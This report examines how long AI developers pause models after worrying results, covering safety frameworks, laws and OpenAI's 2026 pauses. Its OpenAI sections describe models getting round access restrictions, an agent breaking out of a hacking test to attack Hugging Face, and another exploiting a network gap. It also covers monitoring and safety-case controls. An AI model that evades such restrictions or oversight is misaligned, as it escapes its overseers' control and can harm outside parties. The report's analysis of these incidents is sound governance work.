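# How long AI developers pause new models after worrying evaluation results, and what the pauses mean

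## What counts as a pause, and how its length is measured

An AI developer pauses a model when it decides, for stated safety or security reasons, to stop or postpone the model's release, internal use or training. Most known cases date from 2026, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers. The cases raise the questions of how long such pauses last, how far they set developers back given how fast AI now develops, and why developers make them. A two-week pause might make a model safer, or it might mainly show investors, rivals and governments that the developer is careful, or it might do both.

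In public debate, "pausing AI" often means halting the whole field, which is broader than the sense used in this report. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called a field-wide pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would start its next big training run late. That delay is a pause in the narrow sense, so it is consistent with his opposition to a field-wide one.

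### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The first major stage of its development is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, images and other data. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of general-purpose AI. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward the model for good outputs or completed tasks and penalise it for bad outputs. Developers then build the model into a product, with an interface, filters and tools, and deploy it to their own staff or to customers.

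Evaluation has no fixed place in this order. In a 2024 interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei put it near the end, with internal tests and external audits following months of pretraining and then fine-tuning. But developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A worrying result can therefore turn up during training, and there may be no day on which the model was finished and only waiting for release.

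Internal use also begins before testing ends. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier companies typically use their most capable systems in-house for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. For more recent models, the paper notes, outsiders often do not know the exact length of this period. This matters for measuring a pause, because a model that nobody outside the company has seen for two months may be on hold or may be on its normal schedule.

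A pause can come at any of these stages, and its effects depend on which one. Delaying pretraining delays everything that depends on the new model. Pausing RL interrupts the training of a model that already exists and may already be able to run code and use the internet, which is why a developer worried about what a model does during training would pause there. It also affects the source of much recent progress, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. A pause just before release keeps the model from customers but need not slow the training of its successor.

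### Kinds of pause

In a *release hold*, the developer keeps a trained model from all customers or from all but a limited group. The exception makes *limited release* hard to classify. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and, as Delaney and colleagues report, had no plan to sell it generally. The hold ended for the partners but continued for everyone else. A developer can also release a model to the public with its most dangerous abilities blocked and open those abilities to selected testers, so that the hold covers only part of what the model can do. A limited release may therefore be the last step of a pause or the form the pause takes, and only what the developer does later shows which.

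A *pause of internal use* stops the developer's own staff from working with a model. It addresses a different danger from a release hold, which keeps outsiders from misusing the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model in internal use often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code, and a release hold leaves that access in place.

Some researchers call a system internal only if nobody outside the developing organisation can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This seems the better definition for pauses. If a developer barred a model from its research clusters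 but left it available to customers, that would not count as a pause in internal use under the first definition. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, adds that exclusive use by the developer can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. If the developer never planned to release a model, keeping it in-house does not count as a pause in its release.

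In a *training pause*, a developer stops some or all training, or starts it late. When OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had paused "some aspects" of training, but the headline omitted that qualification. Readers can learn little from a statement that a company has paused training unless they know which runs stopped and how much of the company's computing power those runs used.

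*Shelving* means that the developer cancels a planned release and sets no new date for that model. News reports often call this a "delay" too. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) uses the word for GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI gave no new date. The distinction matters because a delay has an end date, so its length can be measured. For a shelved model, an observer can only measure the time elapsed so far, and if the developer moves on to a successor, there is never a final length to report.

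A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. It resembles a pause but applies to every new model, whatever the tests show. One announcement can include several of these measures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported a release hold, a late start to pretraining and a 14-day waiting period, all from the same essay by Amodei, so a single figure for "the length of the pause" would be meaningless.

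### What sets a pause off

Some pauses follow an evaluation result suggesting that the model has a dangerous capability, perhaps one that crosses a threshold in the developer's own policy, or that it behaves in ways nobody authorised. Others follow an incident during testing in which the model's actions have effects beyond the test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still others are precautions, taken without a bad result or an incident. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was new and the company was not sure how safe it was.

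The trigger affects what can end the pause. After a bad test result, the obvious next step is to change the model or its safeguards and run the test again. An incident usually exposes a fault in the test environment too, which engineers also have to repair. A precautionary pause has no failed test to repeat, so the developer more or less has to choose an end date or invent a standard for ending it. Precautionary pauses might therefore tend to last a round number of days or weeks, but there are too few to check.

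The trigger for a pause is not always clear. OpenAI announced its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing both the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about the hacking abilities of a coming model called Astra. Fortune tied the same pause to the incident. Outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered more, or whether either alone would have been enough. The stated trigger is part of the developer's own account, so it calls for the same caution as the dates.

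Still, developers announce all three kinds of pause in the same terms, citing extra time and stronger safeguards. Limiting the comparison to pauses after test results would exclude much of the record because of a distinction that is unclear in the announcements. Including all three kinds and labeling each case by its trigger is sounder.

Stops caused by government intervention differ from voluntary pauses. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after an export-control order, and how OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request and under protest. The length of such a stop depends at least as much on what officials will accept as on the developer's judgement, so it is poor evidence of how long developers pause voluntarily.

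### Where the clock starts and stops

A pause can be measured from any of three moments: the day of the worrying result or incident, the day of the decision to stop, or the day of the announcement. Outsiders often know only the date of the announcement, which can come very late. On 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model and had begun to restore access several weeks earlier. It dated neither event. Measured from the announcement, the pause would have started after it was over. In other cases there is no announcement. The public learned from the press, months later, that Anthropic had held Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 for almost a week of extra tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

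The end of a pause is no easier to date than its start. It could be when work partly resumes, when it fully resumes, or when the model reaches customers, and these dates may be weeks apart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had ended its two-week pause by 1 September 2026, but it had restarted its large RL run only on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The law offers no standard definition. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven included binding requirements to stop a system and none fully specified when operation may resume.

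Three possible starts and three possible ends give nine possible lengths for one pause. The delay that the pause caused differs from all nine. It is the gap between the date on which the release or training actually happened and the *counterfactual date*, when it would have happened without the pause.

A pause is easy to measure when the schedule without it is known. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI under a limit on risk, inserts a pause into a reference schedule called the "full-speed path". The start time and duration then describe the pause completely and determine its effect on every later date. In practice, nobody publishes the full-speed path. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, the planned release date was unclear to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*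 (2026).

Developers sometimes reveal a plan when they abandon it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to launch an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) the following week but was delaying it for more safety tests. But PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* noted that OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer, so the length of the delay could be counted from at least two plans. Anthropic also partly revealed its plan when it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, described the delay as "at least six weeks". The gap between a date in November and one in January could be anywhere from 32 to 91 days, so the months alone can't confirm the six-week figure, which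 comes from Anthropic.

Even a published plan only approximates when a model would have been released without a pause, because plans slip for ordinary reasons. Anthropic first expected to release its model Opus 3.5 in 2024, then stopped naming a year, and The Decoder reported no safety reason for the change. If Anthropic had also announced a safety pause in those months, a comparison with the original plan would have counted the whole delay as part of the pause. The comparison can also miss a pause that a standing rule requires. If a developer includes a 14-day waiting period in every schedule, the plan already contains those days, so the comparison shows no delay.

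### An invented example

Suppose a developer gets a bad evaluation result on day 0, stops training on day 3, resumes part of it on day 17, and releases the model on day 40. Its internal plan, which it never publishes, had scheduled the release for day 30.

| What one measures | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a standstill | day 3 | day 17 | 14 days |
| Bad result to release | day 0 | day 40 | 40 days |
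| Planned release to actual release | day 30 | day 40 | 10 days |

All of these figures are correct. The developer would probably announce a two-week pause, since something visibly stopped for that long. There were 40 days in which to examine the model and repair its safeguards, though 30 of them would have passed anyway. The pause set the developer back 10 days. This is less than 14 because the schedule had some slack, or because the staff used the pause to run tests they would otherwise have run later. The delay could also have been more than 14 days, if the repair had required more training than the plan allowed for.

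Small changes to the example can change the numbers substantially. If the developer doesn't announce the pause until day 20, an outsider who counts from the announcement to the release gets 20 days, which matches none of the three figures. If the stopped runs used only half of the developer's training capacity, the 14-day stop is equivalent to losing 7 days of training at full capacity. And if a software fault would have delayed the release to day 36 anyway, the pause delayed it by only 4 more days, though the developer recorded a 10-day slip.

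An outsider who knows when the bad result and the release happened, but not the planned release date, can still put limits on the delay. The pause delayed the model by at most 40 days, because the model was still unreleased on day 0. The delay could also be zero, because the developer might have already planned to release on day 40.

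## What developers' written policies say about pausing and resuming

Since September 2023, AI developers have published policies on how they will test models for severe risks and what they will do if a test goes badly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such a policy, that four joined later, and that twelve had published theirs by March 2025. The policies record what developers promised, but developers can break or rewrite them. They still help to interpret a pause, because readers can check whether the developer's policy required it or whether it had another cause.

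An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fell short. None of the policies described below sets the length of a halt. Work resumes when the developer meets a condition, so the length depends on how fast its engineers build safeguards and how strictly its managers judge them.

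### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at Critical creates a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

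OpenAI's High and Critical levels lead to different kinds of pause. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but training can continue in the meantime under suitable security. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

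OpenAI's promised halt ends once the company has *specified* the safeguards, which it can do by writing a standard. Another passage requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to build them, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. The company also doesn't define "further development", which could mean work on that one model, on its successors, or on anything with similar abilities. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could halt work on one model and continue training the next.

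*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger. OpenAI does list example safeguards and ways to test them, such as measuring how long it takes to fix a known trick for getting around a model's refusals. But OpenAI calls the list illustrative, and the examples are for High models, so an outsider cannot work out from the text when a pause over a Critical model should end.

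At OpenAI, the process that could lead to a pause begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, so a bad score triggers nothing by itself. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. If that work starts early enough, a model can cross the threshold without a pause.

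The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours short, partial pauses over long, general ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, whose staff do this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

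If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit the exception, and the announcement would let outsiders see when OpenAI uses it. But the Safety Advisory Group also counts rivals' models in the "baseline risk" against which it ordinarily judges a release. A dangerous model elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI less likely to hold a release, even if it never invokes the exception.

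The thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern what a model can do. The framework treats deception or disobedience mainly as a reason for extra safeguards on a model that is already High or Critical. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and it described a new rule for stopping work quickly. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule sets no limit on how long the pause lasts.

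At the same time, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI itself promised to "evolve" it and gave no date. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But when it designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so OpenAI apparently handled its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update first.

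### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic had already promised to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic pledged to hold back more capable models until it had the safeguards for their level, and to stop training them if its safety work could not keep up. A developer can avoid a pause under such a rule by having the safeguards ready. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards instead of holding it back.

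The pledge always had an exception, though people often describe it as unconditional. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception considerably. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the United States government to regulate.

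Anthropic kept decisions inside the company, with some outside oversight. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong, lists escalation of high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

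The news site Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main problem with the new condition is that the promise lapses in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skimp on safeguards. Anthropic also measures its own lead. In its defence, few people would have expected any company to keep an unconditional pledge while rivals overtook it, so the old text may have been worth less than it seemed. Still, publicly breaking a written pledge harms a company, and Anthropic no longer faces that harm if it declines to pause.

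Voluntary pauses became more frequent later that year, so the headline was premature. Anthropic itself delayed pretraining by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that drew on TechCrunch. No written rule seems to have forced the delay. Anthropic can evidently pause without a pledge, but outsiders now have a weaker basis for saying a pause is due.

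### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that worry it, so that tests give some warning. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The plan can include a pause but need not. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if safeguards were not ready, it would either pause deployment or development or add other measures, such as more precise tests. In the 2025 version, it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

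Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list and the company could not reduce the risk. If the model gave significant help towards such a catastrophe without fully enabling it, Meta would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down. Senior leaders would make these decisions. A model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that people could already bring about with a rival's model, so the threshold itself contains an exception for rivals, which Meta could use without announcing it.

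All four developers have at some point reserved the right to loosen their requirements if other developers do less. OpenAI attached the most explicit conditions. If every developer relies on such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements. OpenAI says its conditions should prevent this kind of race to the bottom.

### Safety cases before training

Under a threshold policy, training continues until somebody finds a reason to stop. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed the opposite default, at least for RL. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, which is used in aviation and nuclear power, as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably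 safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team documents how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it. A colleague from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in this safety argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the exchange, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for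 pausing all the affected runs.

Under the new procedure, one unconvinced reviewer can keep a run from starting. This individual veto is a substantial change from the Preparedness Framework, in which the safety group advises and the chief executive can act without it. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and they decide what counts as a convincing case. The guidelines also cover only RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover internal or external deployment.

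In his blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the list far better than current practice but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that address known risks one by one, presumably because a very capable model might find a route that nobody had listed. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Counting blocked attempts would give companies more occasions to pause.

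Part of OpenAI's idea was already in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. This applied only to sufficiently capable models, whereas OpenAI's proposal covers every frontier RL run.

Safety cases would also make pauses harder to count. A team that spends three weeks on its argument before a run has waited three weeks, but it hasn't stopped anything and may have nothing to announce. Amodei's proposed waiting period would last a set number of days whatever the evidence, while the time needed for a safety case would vary. A strong team with a familiar model might finish its case in an afternoon, and a team that cannot answer the dissent might never start the run.

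By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, according to InfoCom. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

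They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next threshold, unless other tests detected the change. OpenAI left open who would enforce the thresholds.

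### Who can order a stop

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed it to require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Restriction, withdrawal and recall affect a model's availability on the European market, so they amount to a release hold. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to order a training pause.

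American law relies mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines for breaches, but gives no official the power to stop a model. Because developers must follow their own frameworks, a written promise could still be enforceable, so it matters which promises a company includes in the framework it publishes to comply with the law.

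OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). The promise to halt development of a Critical model may well be one of these practices, since it applies before any deployment. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI says it has since asked California to extend SB 53 to the training stage, but the extension it describes would require monitoring and stronger security.

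New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

Governments can also use powers not designed for AI safety, as the United States did with the export-control order of June 2026. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. Mowshowitz quotes the state's argument that OpenAI should welcome the motion because it claims it cannot stop unless the government forces it to. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, not for one company. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that it would "slow or stop" any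 system it could not sufficiently safeguard. The Florida motion would take that decision away from OpenAI and allow development to resume only after a third party approved the safeguards.

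## OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Between 20 July and 28 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed five episodes in which it had stopped using, training or releasing models for safety reasons. A capability threshold from the Preparedness Framework played a part in only one, the August slowdown over Astra. In the other four, OpenAI was reacting to what its models had done, such as getting round restrictions or exceeding their instructions. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own posts, and the company tended to be more exact about when work restarted than when it stopped.

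### The long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited use of it inside the company. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that the model had behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

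In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark where results were meant to be posted on a code-sharing site, and it got past the restrictions on outside access and published them there. OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem and kept trying after a security check blocked the first attempt.

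OpenAI then stopped internal deployment of the model but continued developing it. During the pause, the company retrained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI gave no indication that training stopped.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a condition for restoring access when it withdrew it. Its July post described the test it eventually applied. OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was an unsuccessful attempt by the model to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which some readers will not consider minor. OpenAI gave no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell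 how large the improvement was or how large it had to be.

The length of the pause is unknown. OpenAI restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July, probably in June or early July, but didn't say when the pause began. The date of the public contribution can be looked up, and would give a rough earliest start if OpenAI acted only after that incident. OpenAI did a good deal of work during the pause, so a stop of only a few days seems unlikely, though that is a guess. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many people lost access.

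The late disclosure could easily confuse readers. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news site, began its report by saying that OpenAI "has temporarily paused" the model's internal deployment, and mentioned only near the end that deployment had resumed.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and broke out of the test environment. Fortune reported that they also hacked four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it had never intended to release. A release hold would therefore not have reduced the danger, and OpenAI had to stop work inside the company.

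OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided, workload by workload, what could safely resume. It gave no dates for these steps. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused pending stronger security, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to new environments first.

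The two-week pause was a separate measure that applied to RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, including some of Astra's training. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had imposed the pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also continued with other research and customer products during the slowdown, according to Fortune.

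OpenAI did not publish the start or end date of the two-week pause. On 18 August it described the pause in the past tense, so a full two weeks must have begun by about 4 August. The pause presumably started no earlier than 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack. The exact dates matter because another worrying result arrived on 6 August.

OpenAI had already paused internal use of the long-horizon model, and had disclosed that pause four weeks before Fortune's article. Fortune nevertheless called the later pause the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns, which may be right for training.

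### Astra's test results

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had spent the previous few days testing the model's programming and hacking abilities and had consulted experts. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level and was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It added that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

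This pause affected only some of the work on Astra. Activities that already met the requirements could continue, and the rest could resume once they did. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but OpenAI did not publish how many or what share of the model's development they made up. It also doesn't seem to have announced when the last of the paused work restarted.

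If the two-week RL pause began by 4 August, it began before OpenAI reached its formal conclusion about Astra, so that conclusion could not have been the original reason for the pause. Early test results might have contributed, since testing was under way that week. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference earlier that week, before OpenAI reached its conclusion, that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

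OpenAI's own explanations differed. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the Astra results, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it linked the RL pause to the break-in alone. The later explanation fits the dates better, but the earlier one makes sense for the whole slowdown, which by then included measures taken for both reasons.

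OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run, intended for future versions of Astra, had both causes. In its August post, the company said it was first using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. It started the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. It did not say how much evidence of alignment it had wanted or whether it had obtained it.

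It is unclear whether OpenAI held this run before it started or partway through. On 18 August, OpenAI called the run "planned", which suggests it had not begun, but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. The hold lasted at least 10 days, from 18 to 28 August. If it began at the same time as the two-week pause, it lasted between 24 and 39 days.

| What stopped | Main reason | Start | End |
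|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could run code or use internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | July, exact day unknown | Case by case; many still stopped on 18 August |
| RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Hugging Face break-in | Between 20 July and about 4 August (inferred) | Two weeks later |
| Largest planned RL run | Both the break-in and Astra's results | Unknown | 28 August |
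| Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's results | 7 August | Case by case; no final date |
| Release of Astra | Astra's results | 7 August (announcement) | 3 September, for a limited group first |

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. Further tests had confirmed the dangerous capability OpenAI suspected, and the company ended the hold because it was satisfied with the safeguards. It gave no date for restarting the smaller experimental runs it was still holding back.

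The order of events also meant that OpenAI never had to act on its promise to halt further development of a Critical model. While the safeguards were incomplete, Astra was officially only a possible Critical model. By the time OpenAI designated it Critical, the company considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI slowed development in the meantime, which Axios reported the framework required, but some of Astra's development continued throughout.

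OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It started with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. The company continued to withhold the most powerful hacking abilities from everyone except a small group of testers.

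The length of OpenAI's delay is unknown. The 27 days do not measure it, because it depends on an original launch date that OpenAI did not publish. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release", which implies that there was an earlier schedule. The delay was about two or three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch Astra in mid-August, but it could have been close to zero if the original date was early September.

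### The September training pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's launch, another research model got onto the internet. An agent in a training run was supposed to find information using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The access was limited, and the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, but OpenAI counts circumventing restrictions as misalignment, whatever the purpose.

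OpenAI first stopped this run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause also covered models no longer in training if they were using tools. This was the broadest pause OpenAI announced in 2026. The company published its decision on 25 September, five days after the incident.

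OpenAI stopped so much over a limited breach because of an earlier promise. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Other runs may have relied on the same network restrictions, and if so, OpenAI could no longer trust their safety arguments either. Under the training guidelines OpenAI published in September, a flaw of this kind triggers the plan for pausing all affected runs.

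The first run to be stopped should have halted automatically but didn't, and staff were then unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the activity. It is unclear whether this alert had top priority, so the delay may not have broken the rule.

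OpenAI's conditions for resuming were that it confirm it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Whether the gap is closed is fairly easy to judge, but testers can always look for longer, and OpenAI didn't specify how much testing would be enough or what result it needed. The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper, quoted a looser version, in which training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

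OpenAI set no such condition for the affected model and decided not to resume its training at all, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Beijing Business Today reported that the company would begin a new run with more alignment measures, and that ChatGPT and the public API would keep working normally. The newspaper gave OpenAI's document the title of the August post, so details that appear only in its report need some caution. Its statement about ChatGPT and the API is consistent with the wording of OpenAI's decision, which concerned training, evaluation and tool use within the company's research.

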